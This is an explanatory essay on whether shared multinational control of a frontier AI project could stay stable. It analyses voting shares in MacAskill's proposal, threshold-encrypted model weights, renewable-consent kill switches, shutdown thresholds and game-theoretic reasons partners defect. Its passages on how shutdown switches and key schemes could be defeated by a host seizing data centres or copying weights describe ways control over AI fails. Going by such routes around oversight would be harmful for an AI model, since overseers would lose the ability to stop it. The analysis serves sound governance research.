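# Can shared multi-party control of a frontier AI system stay stable?

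## What it means to share control of an AI system

Shared control of an AI system means that no single party can make certain decisions about the system without the others. The parties may be states, companies or both. Several researchers and policy groups have proposed shared control of a frontier AI system, meaning one at or near the highest capability at the time. Under their plans, a group of countries would build the system together and keep the power to veto important decisions and to shut the system down. Nobody knows whether that power would survive a serious quarrel or a change in which country is strongest.

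As of December 2026, no multinational project of this kind operates at the frontier. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research lab that seven European states and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. It is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), says that private partners have committed €800 million over five years and that the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. That equals about 11,400 chips running around the clock. By comparison, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American stock of AI chips in October 2025 at the equivalent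 of 1,079,000 H100s, a high-end Nvidia chip. Evidence on whether shared control lasts therefore has to come from older partnerships over nuclear weapons, satellites, uranium enrichment and other costly technologies, which only partly resemble an AI project.

### What there is to control

To train an AI system, a developer runs large amounts of data through many thousands of chips, which adjust a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the system does its tasks well. The chips and data centres are usually called compute. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the system.

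*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists data, algorithms, compute and skilled people as the inputs to AI. Chips are much easier to keep control of than algorithms or trained models. They are physical, so their owner can lock the building or cut the power, and a large cluster draws so much electricity that outsiders can detect it. Algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and one party's copy takes nothing away from another's. Ten partners can divide a stock of chips between them, but any partner with a copy of the weights has the complete model.

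Leaks therefore matter more than they would in a jointly owned factory. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation report which found that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which different proposals define differently.) Know-how also leaks when the engineers who managed the last training run leave, because they remember which experiments failed and why.

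Members can also share control over the rules that the developer trains the model to follow. Developers write these rules in a document, called a model spec or a constitution, that covers how the system should behave and whose instructions it should accept. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that sketches a treaty for such a project, proposes that members jointly decide what limits to place on this document. It suggests, for example, that the system must not be loyal to any single country or person. Members would also decide together which company does the work, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights.

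Deciding to stop training a model is separate from deciding to stop a finished model from running. Large training runs happen in a few big clusters, so a party that can cut the power can halt one. But a finished model can run wherever someone has taken the weights, and once the developer has published them, no party can stop everyone from running it.

### Owners, voters and whoever has the machines

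Describing shared control of an AI system requires separate terms for several rights and powers. An ordinary company doesn't need these distinctions because the owners vote, their votes bind the managers, and the managers run the plant. Ownership is a legal claim on the asset and its profits. Votes decide what the project does. A veto is a party's right to stop a decision by refusing consent. Shutdown authority is both the right and the practical ability to stop the system from training or running. Physical possession means having the chips and the weights within reach.

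A dispute at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, separated nearly all of these kinds of control. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister took the power to veto or reverse company decisions that might harm the firm or Europe's chip supply, a step that the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls highly exceptional. A week later a Dutch court placed Wingtech's 99% stake under custodianship, according to Caixin Global's *Wingtech's Nexperia China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Parent* (2025). Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer vote its shares.

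About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to the head of its Chinese unit in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The unit told its employees they could disregard directives from Dutch headquarters, as van Gerven reported in *Nexperia China declares independence from Dutch HQ*. The Dutch side then stopped sending wafers, the silicon discs that become chips. This was the closest thing it had to an off switch. The Chinese unit looked for wafers elsewhere, and by September 2026 it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain. The dispute hurt both sides financially. Nexperia booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech's revenue fell 94% in the first half of 2026,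 and the company complained that the business outside China no longer followed its instructions, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026).

The Nexperia case is relevant to negotiated arrangements for sharing control, but it is not a test of one, because nobody at the company had agreed to share control with the Dutch state, which imposed its veto during a quarrel. The managers in Dongguan did not need to overturn the minister's order to get around it, because they could keep the plant running. A state hosting a joint project's data centre would be in much the same position. It would probably be less exposed to a supply cut, at least for a while, because a trained model runs on electricity and on chips that are already there.

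Shares offer even weaker protection where a government can override them. *Open Global Investment*, an essay on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's plan to let investors around the world buy into AGI companies, notes the standing objection that the plan assumes governments will respect property rights and not nationalise the companies, and that some governments would not respect those rights.

### What counts as stable

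Shared control is stable if the partners can still use their agreed powers when one partner wants to ignore those powers and has the means to do so. This is a stricter standard than longevity, because a joint body can run for thirty years without a disagreement serious enough to show whether its vetoes would hold. Partners can also amend their rules or close a project on an agreed date without making shared control unstable, as long as every member's powers remain intact.

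Suppose three countries jointly train an AI system in a data centre in one of them. Their joint control could end in a break-up, in which they pursue separate projects. If each leaves with a copy of the weights, the world goes from one frontier project to three. Joint control could also end in consolidation, in which one partner comes to decide alone. The host country might seize the data centre, or the other two might stop objecting to its decisions because they expect it to go ahead anyway. In the second case, consolidation is hard to date because votes can continue for years after they stop affecting decisions.

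The three could also deadlock, staying together but unable to decide. How dangerous this is depends on what happens by default when they can't agree. If every member must consent to each new training run, deadlock halts the project, but if members must agree before anyone may switch off a running system, deadlock leaves it running.

Orderly renegotiation is a fourth outcome. Using the procedure they agreed to, partners may shift votes toward a member that now pays more, return some powers to national governments, or close the project and divide its assets. None of these is necessarily a failure. But renegotiation is hard to distinguish from slow consolidation, since a weaker partner may accept new terms only because it has no alternative. A workable test is whether the partners who gave something up still hold a power they could use against the strongest one.

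### One shared system or several restrained ones

States worried about AI could also leave development with the current developers and agree on limits. Each developer would keep its own system, chips and staff, and promise not to cross some line, such as a cap on the compute used in a training run. Sastry and colleagues class a joint "megaproject" as a way of allocating compute, but class compute caps and multiparty control of risky training runs as ways of enforcing rules. Under multiparty control, several parties would have to approve a large run, but they would not need to own the resulting model together.

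How a party cheats depends on the arrangement. A developer that has promised to respect a limit cheats by training in secret, so the other signatories need a way to inspect its data centres. A partner in a joint project may be able to cheat openly by no longer listening to the others, as the managers in Dongguan did.

Some plans combine the two, since a joint project offers little safety if every member may also run a competing project of its own. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes the most sweeping version, which pairs a single exclusive facility with a moratorium on AGI development anywhere else.

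### The case for sharing, and the doubts

Many supporters of shared control fear that one state or firm will hold decisive power. Forethought argues that a project under several governments would constrain each of them and so lower the risk of a dictatorship built on AI. Countries without a frontier developer have a more immediate worry, which is that they could lose access to frontier AI. In 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that it would extend access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later the US government directed it to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The US government later lifted the restriction, but *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) treats the episode as a reminder that much of the world has frontier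 AI only as long as the US government allows it. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency, where a country adopts American or Chinese systems on terms that the supplier can change, and weakness, where it holds back and falls behind.

The second motive is to save money. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but training one costs a small country as much as a large one, so countries can save a lot by splitting the training cost. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of the leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, when the computing cluster behind it would cost $20.6 billion. Forethought, extrapolating the growth in compute, projects that the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The gap between these projections makes budgeting hard. If the lower figures are right, a rich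 mid-sized state could plausibly pay for a single training run. The *Blueprint* argues that it could not keep paying for successive runs and the research between them, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise finds that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone.

Supporters also argue that shared control is more legitimate, because more than one government should have authority over a technology that affects everyone. However, Forethought favours a small founding group because it could agree quickly, and admits that such a group would not represent most of the world's people.

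Doubters expect a committee of governments to be slow. If a joint project falls behind its competitors, it no longer controls the frontier, regardless of its charter. Forethought adds that bureaucratic incompetence could itself lead to an AI takeover. Leaks are a second worry, since each additional government gives more people access to the weights. A joint project would probably be less secure than one run by a single government, but government involvement might make it more secure than a private company.

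The hardest objection to a joint project is that it could concentrate power. If it becomes the only project, no rival remains to check its leaders. Supporters want that monopoly because a developer without close competitors can slow down. Much of this disagreement depends on whether shared control stays stable. While the vetoes work, several governments watch one another within the sole project. If one government consolidates control, it holds the only frontier system, which its former partners helped pay for.

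### Questions to put to each case

Five questions make it possible to compare past partnerships with one another and with a future AI project.

1. Who could act alone? Some partners have the money, skill and materials to carry on without the rest. Others acquire them along the way, often from the partnership itself, so the answer at the start may differ from the answer ten years later.
2. Who held the asset? This covers whose territory it stood on and whose staff operated it, and also whether anyone could copy it.
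3. How did the partners count votes? They may have counted one vote per member or weighted votes by investment or use. It also matters how large a majority they required, and how small a group could block a decision.
4. What did it cost to leave? A partner that walks out may forfeit money, supplies or access. It may also take the most valuable thing with it.
5. How did the arrangement end, if it has ended? Besides telling a break-up from consolidation, deadlock or renegotiation, the answer should say whether anyone ever used a veto against a partner that was able to ignore it.

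## What the proposals for a joint AI project say about votes, keys and shutdown

Proposals on this scale rarely specify how many votes each party would get. The philosopher William MacAskill gives numbers in his note for Forethought, a research organisation, so readers can work out who would win a vote. He proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite consortium whose members voted roughly in proportion to how much they invested in it and used it. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. He calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

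Nine states would found the project. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill picks because the semiconductor supply chain depends on them. He leaves out Taiwan, the largest producer of AI chips, to make it easier for China to join later.

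### Who would win a vote

MacAskill divides the equity, meaning the ownership shares in the project, like this:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Only countries can vote, and their votes depend on how much equity they hold. A company that buys shares gets part of the profits but no vote. Countries in good standing are non-members that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. They would divide half of their 10% equally and the other half by population.

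Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold on its own. MacAskill accepts this as necessary to get the United States to join. He thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is that the United States dominates AGI anyway.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The United States can block any of them, because everyone else together has at most 48%. Passing one is harder, because the United States and all eight other founders together have 67%, only a third of a percentage point more than required. If the eight split their 15% equally, each would have just under 1.9%, and if even one refused, the United States would need votes from outside the founding group.

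If countries buy all the shares on sale, every share carries a vote, and opponents of a major decision need just over a third of the votes to block it. The eight smaller founders and all the countries in good standing have 25% between them, so to block the United States they would also need the support of buyers with more than 8%.

If companies bought the whole 23% stake, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. MacAskill doesn't specify in his main text or draft treaty whether "two thirds" would then mean two thirds of all equity or of the remaining votes. If it means all equity, the United States would need almost 15 more points from partners who hold 25, and partners with a little over 10 points could block it. If it means the remaining votes, the United States would have 52/77 of them, or 67.5%, and could reach two thirds alone. MacAskill's summary gives the United States 52% of the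 votes, so he probably did not intend this result.

Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 percentage points to bring it about, which seems unlikely. Unsold shares could have the same effect, though. MacAskill would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs, so all of it might be unsold on the project's first day. If only issued shares count, the United States would start with 67.5% of the votes. The draft treaty is unclear on whether countries in good standing receive votes as well as profits. If they also have no votes, the United States would start with 52/67, or 78%.

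MacAskill's summary includes another requirement that would make the recount matter much less. A major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of nine), however many votes each holds. The United States would therefore need five other founders to agree, and any four founders could block the decision. But the draft treaty at the end of the note omits this requirement and requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission may be a slip in a plain-English sketch, but it would be serious if left in. Amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so a member with two thirds of the votes could rewrite everything else in it.

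### What the two-thirds rule leaves out

The major decisions listed in the draft treaty include choosing the contractor, setting limits on the model's rules of behaviour, deploying and releasing models, judging whether a country is in good standing, and enforcing the project's agreements.

The list does not include starting or pausing a training run, or switching off a model already in use. The members would have to adopt a "responsible scaling policy" by two thirds of the votes, and that policy could contain rules for stopping. Without such rules, the United States could decide these questions with its simple majority.

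The list also omits permission to train outside the project. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the computation used in training, unless the project approves. Under the draft, the United States could use its own votes to approve a run by an American company. The company would still have to accept oversight to verify that it was not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. But if it broke that condition, enforcement would be a major decision, which the United States could block.

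These gaps would be easy to close in a real negotiation. A longer list of major decisions would protect the smaller founders more than a few extra percentage points of equity, because no plausible purchase of shares would end the American majority.

### Consensus, private shareholders and open questions

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty that divides authority equally between two powers. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict the research that leads towards superintelligence, until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely, but it would not set up a joint project. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day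 to day.

This arrangement mostly fails safely, because the existing restrictions stay in force if the two cannot agree on a change. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side can withhold it. The head of the technical body can change the limits at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

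Consensus works less well against a council member that cheats. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the council's unanimous approval, so China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory. Each could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The technical body may order a pause in a worrying training run, but the general veto, read literally, lets either power cancel the order. The last safeguard in the draft is a clause on "Protective Actions", which allows any party with credible evidence to act alone, with measures up to and including military strikes on AI hardware. The council reviews such an action only afterwards.

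*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a plan that would give private shareholders real power. In Bostrom's example, an American company issues three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone might buy the first class, but the others could go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Such weights can concentrate control in very few shares. If one share in a thousand carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, the owners of the 1,000-vote shares would cast just over half of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely.

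Bostrom's main check is a "dual veto" between company and government. The company can decline to build something, and the American government can forbid it or halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety standards. Other governments have less power. They can buy shares, perhaps up to a cap of 20% for any one country, and regulate the company's products at home. Bostrom also expects investment by political and business elites to help, since they would have a financial reason to oppose the company's seizure. MacAskill gives up this protection by offering companies profits without votes, although they would still lose money if a government took over.

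Abecassis and colleagues leave the voting rules to the founding members. They ask for "agile" governance, in which member states oversee appointed leaders who can act without a long search for consensus. The members would be mid-sized powers, so probably none would come close to 52%. The United States would have some power over the project even without a vote, because the plan relies on continued access to advanced chips, which mostly come from American companies. The founders would also choose whether to license their models, run them through a central body or publish them. Publishing a model would end their power to shut it down.

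The oldest of these plans, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, dates from 2023 and relies on a monopoly. Its single facility would monitor models during training and abort any run that showed signs of dangerous capabilities. Everyone else would have to stay below a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. A moratorium on MAGIC's terms would now have to deal with these existing systems, including some whose weights anyone can download.

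### Splitting a key among nine founders

MacAskill adds two technical measures to guard against a partner that ignores the votes. In both cases he has in mind the United States, which might seize the data centres once it had AGI. The founders would encrypt the model weights and share out the parts, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The data centres would also have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members could access. He proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible", and neither measure appears in his draft treaty.

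A threshold key would fit the encryption plan. It is a secret split among several holders so that a set number of them must combine their parts to use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. In the simplest version, any two holders can recover a secret number. The designer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, and gives each holder one point on the line. A single point is useless, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Two points fix the line and reveal the secret. For a six-of-nine key, the designer uses a curve that takes six points to fix, and hands out nine. (Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, like hours on a clock, so that five points give no hint at all.)

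With a six-of-nine key, any six founders can unlock the weights over the objections of the other three, and any four can keep them locked. Each founder holds one part regardless of equity, so the United States would hold no more of the key than New Zealand, and the other founders could unlock the weights without US consent. Four of the smaller founders, with perhaps 7.5% of the equity, could refuse to unlock a model that the members had voted to deploy. A treaty would have to state whether a vote or the key holders' decision prevails when the two conflict. It would also need a plan for lost parts, since losing four would lock the weights permanently.

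A key of this kind controls whether the weights can be decrypted, but it gives the founders little control over what happens afterward. Chips need the weights to run the model, and in most systems they need them unencrypted. Once six founders have combined their parts of the key, a founder that changes its mind cannot take its part back.

Bostrom describes a way round this that requires countries to keep renewing their consent. Each country in a group receives its own cryptographic key and periodically sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. In his example, no country can stop the system alone, but any two thirds of them can. With nine countries, the machines would keep running if four or more sent messages and stop if three or fewer did. A host can defeat an ordinary kill switch by blocking its signal, but blocking the signals in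 this scheme would stop the machines.

Scher and colleagues mention two harsher measures that the draft treaty does not include. Officials could install switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chip clusters. Manufacturers could also build locks into new chips so that the chips work only while several governments keep approving them, though this would need new hardware. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, hopes that states will one day hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but he plans for a world without such keys, in which he thinks great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

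### How many members it should take to stop the system

MacAskill does not say whether one founder could use the kill switch alone or several would have to act together, though the choice matters a great deal.

Suppose each of nine members has a 5% chance each year of ordering a stop by mistake, perhaps because of a false alarm or a hacked account. Suppose also that each member is 90% likely to support a stop when one is needed, and that the members act independently. If any one member can stop the system, the chance that all nine avoid a mistake in a given year is 0.95⁹, or 63%, so a mistaken stop happens in 37% of years. If all nine must agree, mistaken stops almost never happen, but a needed stop succeeds only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the time.

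| Members needed for a stop | Chance of a mistaken stop in a year | Chance that a needed stop happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 37% | Almost 100% |
| Any four | 0.06% | 99.99% |
| Any six | 0.0001% | 99% |
| All nine | Almost zero | 39% |

The middle rows are too optimistic because they assume that governments decide independently. In practice, governments read the same intelligence, buy the same software and come under pressure from the same ally. If the five members of the Five Eyes alliance always acted as one, a six-of-nine stop would be impossible without them, and the chance of a needed stop would fall from 99% to 90%. A four-of-nine rule would do better, at 97%, because the other four founders could still order a stop together. But the chance of a mistaken stop under that rule would rise from 0.06% to about 5% a year, since one false alarm in the alliance would be enough to cause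 one.

The table also gives both errors equal weight, but a mistaken short pause is probably less serious than a missed stop. The pause wastes some computing time and loses some business, while the missed stop may be impossible to put right. A project could let a few members order a pause of several days and require many more to extend it. The thirty-day emergency rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues is similar. A switch that destroys the chips would need a higher threshold.

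The worst case for a vote on stopping is that the strongest member opposes it. If the United States always refused and each of the other eight members still had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, at least six would agree 96% of the time. Six of nine members could therefore overrule the United States under the voting rule, but the order would have to take effect in data centres, half of which are in the United States.

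### What keys cannot recover

Keys and switches protect only the encrypted weights on particular machines. If a founder copied the weights while they were decrypted, the others could refuse to unlock the next model for that founder, but they could not take back the copy.

Locking the weights also wouldn't remove the know-how needed to train new ones. MacAskill proposes hiring one or more companies to do the development, and his examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are all American or American-owned. If the United States broke with its partners, it might lose the right to the locked weights but keep many of the people who had trained them. With half of the project's chips, those people could start again. A stop signal might then delay them by only months, depending on how much of the computing power it disabled.

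Whoever controls a building could also remove a switch or move the chips elsewhere, unless the hardware was designed to stop working when tampered with. Spreading the data centres across countries limits the damage any one host could do. In MacAskill's proposal, the founders outside the United States would host the other half of the data centres and could keep control of them. Bostrom also relies on foreign governments being able to seize data centres on their territory as a last resort. He hopes the American government would be less inclined to attempt a takeover if it knew it could not capture everything.

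MAGIC would put its facility in a neutral country, such as Singapore. No great power would then have the machines on its own territory, but every member would depend on the host country's ability to resist pressure. MAGIC would also disconnect sensitive systems from the internet to prevent theft. That makes a remote kill switch harder to build, because a stop order from a distant capital would need its own secure line or trusted staff in the building.

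The smaller founders would still have some leverage that doesn't depend on cryptography. MacAskill lists threats they could use to bring the United States into the project, such as withholding the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, selling them to China instead, or closing their markets to American AI. They could repeat those threats later. But cutting off new equipment works slowly against a partner that already has a trained model and the chips to run it.

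### Rules for leaving

MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. It is meant as an interim arrangement, which members would replace within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Members would not be free to leave before then. As Finke explains, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally rules out withdrawal from a treaty that does not mention it, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Otherwise, a member needs the consent of all the others, or has to show that circumstances have changed so fundamentally that its original consent no longer applies. Finke thinks a country outside the agreement with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might be such a change.

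A state that badly wanted to leave would probably weigh what it stood to lose rather than wait for a court to settle this. Under MacAskill's plan, members can buy frontier chips, and countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade. Losing that trade would hurt New Zealand far more than the United States, where the leading chip designers are.

The draft also has no provision for a departing founder's part of the key. The project would own the models, so the founder would have no legal claim to a copy, but it could keep its part of the key. If four founders left with their parts, the remaining five could no longer open the model. The members could avoid this by issuing new parts after each departure, provided enough holders cooperated before they left.

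Proposed agreements to limit AI cover withdrawal in more detail. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let a country withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, a condition also found in arms control treaties. During that year the country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters under supervision, and other states would still be allowed to use force against it if it later worked towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues note that they could not readily find duties this extensive in earlier treaties. A government that has decided to race ahead would have little reason to carry them out.

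Finke prefers four months' notice. He imagines an outsider that has obtained enough chips to match the members and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could keep the members bound by the agreement while the outsider caught up. But in a joint project, a short notice period also gives the remaining partners less time to change keys, move chips or find a new contractor.

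### What governments had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026, no government had adopted any of these voting or key schemes for a frontier system. Governments had gone furthest in pooling money and computing power, and dependence on the United States was a strong motive. In August, the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that Europe had no say in the American decision that cut off access to Anthropic's models in June and could not appeal it.

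The most direct response so far is EFAI, the new European research lab. Telecompaper, which calls it the European Future AI Lab, puts its initial funding at over €1 billion, about a twentieth of what Abecassis and colleagues expect a single leading computing cluster to cost in 2028. The European Union is also seeking bids for seven large AI computing centres, as Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported in July. A joint project could train its models there, but users can share computing without sharing authority over what each of them builds. The centres may also come later than planners hoped, since the bridge-power blueprint had counted on five by 2027 and the call for bids opened only in mid-2026.

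The United States has been more willing to cooperate on supply chains. It and nine partners signed a declaration on securing them under a programme called Pax Silica, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The Netherlands, whose machines MacAskill treats as a source of leverage, joined the alliance in the summer of 2026. Government.nl's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) presents membership as a way to strengthen the supply chain from raw materials to finished products. These closer ties could make it harder for the Dutch to threaten to withhold their machines.

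In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked United Nations members to consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), but the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan did not. At least three of MacAskill's nine founders therefore stayed out of a much weaker commitment than the one he proposes. China, France and India did not sign either.

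Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a further statement from November, describes the risks of frontier models as global and more than any one state, company or international organisation can manage. In September, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

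## Why partners leave or take over

Even if governments agreed on votes and keys, each would keep comparing the joint project with what it could do alone. Economists and political scientists have studied that comparison for decades, mostly to explain wars, juntas and the boundaries of companies. Their models assume rational partners and leave out much of real politics, but they are still useful here because they make different predictions about who ends a partnership and when, and historical records can settle some of those differences.

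### What each partner could get alone

A partner's outside option is what it could get by leaving or acting alone, minus any losses caused by leaving. If the partners can divide the project's value as they like, and nobody can force them to stay, the partnership lasts only if its joint value is at least the sum of their outside options. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) calls the difference between the joint value and that sum the bargaining surplus. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) likewise assumes that a group can always split up if its parts are worth more separately.

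Suppose partners A and B run a project worth 100 a year. Alone, A could make 50 and B could make 10, which leaves 40 to bargain over. The joint work then teaches A's engineers nearly everything they need, so that A could make 95 alone. A now wants at least 95 and B still wants at least 10, so no split of the 100 can satisfy both.

| Situation | A's outside option | B's outside option | What B can get out of 100 |
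|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 10 | 10 to 50 |
| After A has learned to work alone | 95 | 10 | No split satisfies both |
| The same, with an exit cost of 20 for A | 75 | 10 | 10 to 25 |

This partnership can fail even if nobody cheats or quarrels. The project is worth as much as before, but A leaves because the joint work went well. An exit cost of 20 makes a deal possible again, but B can now get at most 25, when it could once have got 50. If A's exit cost is B's only protection, B should expect to keep its seat but lose much of its influence.

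It also matters whether B can waive the exit cost. Once A has learned to work alone, the two are worth 105 apart and 100 together. If they currently split the 100 as 80 and 20, A could pay B 12 to waive the cost. That would leave A with 83 and B with 22, so both would gain. If the exit cost comes from a penalty clause or a supply that B controls, B is therefore likely to accept payment to release A sooner or later. A cost that B can't waive, such as the time needed to build a new power station, holds the partners together more firmly.

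In the table both partners know all the numbers. Real partners know their own prospects better than each other's, and they have a reason to exaggerate them. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives this as one of two main reasons why rational states fail to find a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. If A could make 70 alone, but B thinks A is bluffing and offers 60, A leaves and they lose a surplus of 20.

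### Promises a rising partner cannot make

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, in which a partner cannot credibly promise not to use power it expects to gain later. This can happen even when neither side hides anything or misreads the other.

In his model, state A proposes a division of some prize in every period, and state B accepts it or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will rise to p₂ in the next period, where it stays. Once A is stronger it will demand more, because B will then have to accept more. A may sincerely want to promise restraint, but no court exists to hold it to the promise. B therefore has to compare war now with a worse peace later. It fights when

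δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of fighting and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much B values a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff today. In Fearon's account B need not expect an attack. It fears the terms it will have to live with once A is stronger.

If B is very patient, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero, so even a small rise in A's power would lead to war. That result seems too pessimistic, and it arises partly because the condition counts the damage from war once but the benefits in every future period. Powell instead assumes that fighting destroys a fixed fraction, d, of everything there is to divide. Patient states then fight only if the rise in A's chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d. If fighting destroys 20% of the value, they fight only if A's chance of winning rises by more than 25 percentage points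 in one period.

Partners in a joint project can confront each other without going to war. B might cut off supplies or take over a data centre on its own territory. Suppose the project is worth 100 a year, a confrontation would permanently destroy a fifth of that, and the winner would keep the rest. B would have a 50% chance of winning this year and a 10% chance from next year on. If B confronts A now, it can expect 40 a year. If B waits, A can offer it at most the entire 100 this year. From next year, A could expect 72 a year by confronting B, which leaves at most 28 a year for B. The totals for B are equal after six years, and over any longer period B gains more by confronting A now.

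The same shift would be less dangerous if it came slowly. Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus within a single period. At ten points a year, each year's change would be worth 8 to A, well under the 20 that a confrontation destroys, so this condition would no longer hold.

B can also act before any confrontation by withholding the engineers, data or materials that would make A stronger. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns were reluctant largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and Fearon thinks this may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

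Small concessions are safer than large ones. Powell reworks a later model of Fearon's, in which two states bargain over territory that provides military strength. As long as each small piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, they never fight, because the stronger state takes a little at a time and the other always slightly prefers conceding to fighting. War happens only if a concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. Chips are more like ordinary land, since partners can hand them over in small lots, while a copy of the model weights is more like the pass. B could therefore reasonably let A's share of the compute grow for years and still refuse to give A its first copy of the weights.

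On Powell's account, the main obstacle to sharing a model is that promises can't be enforced, rather than that the model can't be divided. Two states that want the same indivisible thing could draw lots, with each side's chance equal to its chance of winning a war, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser would have to accept the result, and nobody can enforce that promise either.

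Fearon says the rising side can avert an early attack by giving away some of its new strength. In the classical European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains as well, and sometimes did. He also points out that B has its own commitment problem. If B could bind itself now to resist later, however much harm it would suffer, it would lose no bargaining power and would not need to fight early. A key that members must keep renewing comes close to such a commitment, because the machines stop unless B acts.

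Guarding against a partner also costs money every year. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In a joint project, the partners would have to pay for inspectors, duplicate staff and secure buildings. In the table's last row, the partners have 15 to spare, so they would do better to part if watching each other costs them more than 15 a year.

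### When future losses stop deterring

The usual counterargument is that partners have a reason to cooperate if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each partner earns 10 in every round of cooperation, and there is always an 80% chance of another round. Each partner then earns 50 on average by cooperating. A partner that cheats gets 30 but nothing afterwards, because the others stop cooperating. Since 30 is less than 50, it cooperates, and the longer the partners expect to work together, the stronger its reason to do so.

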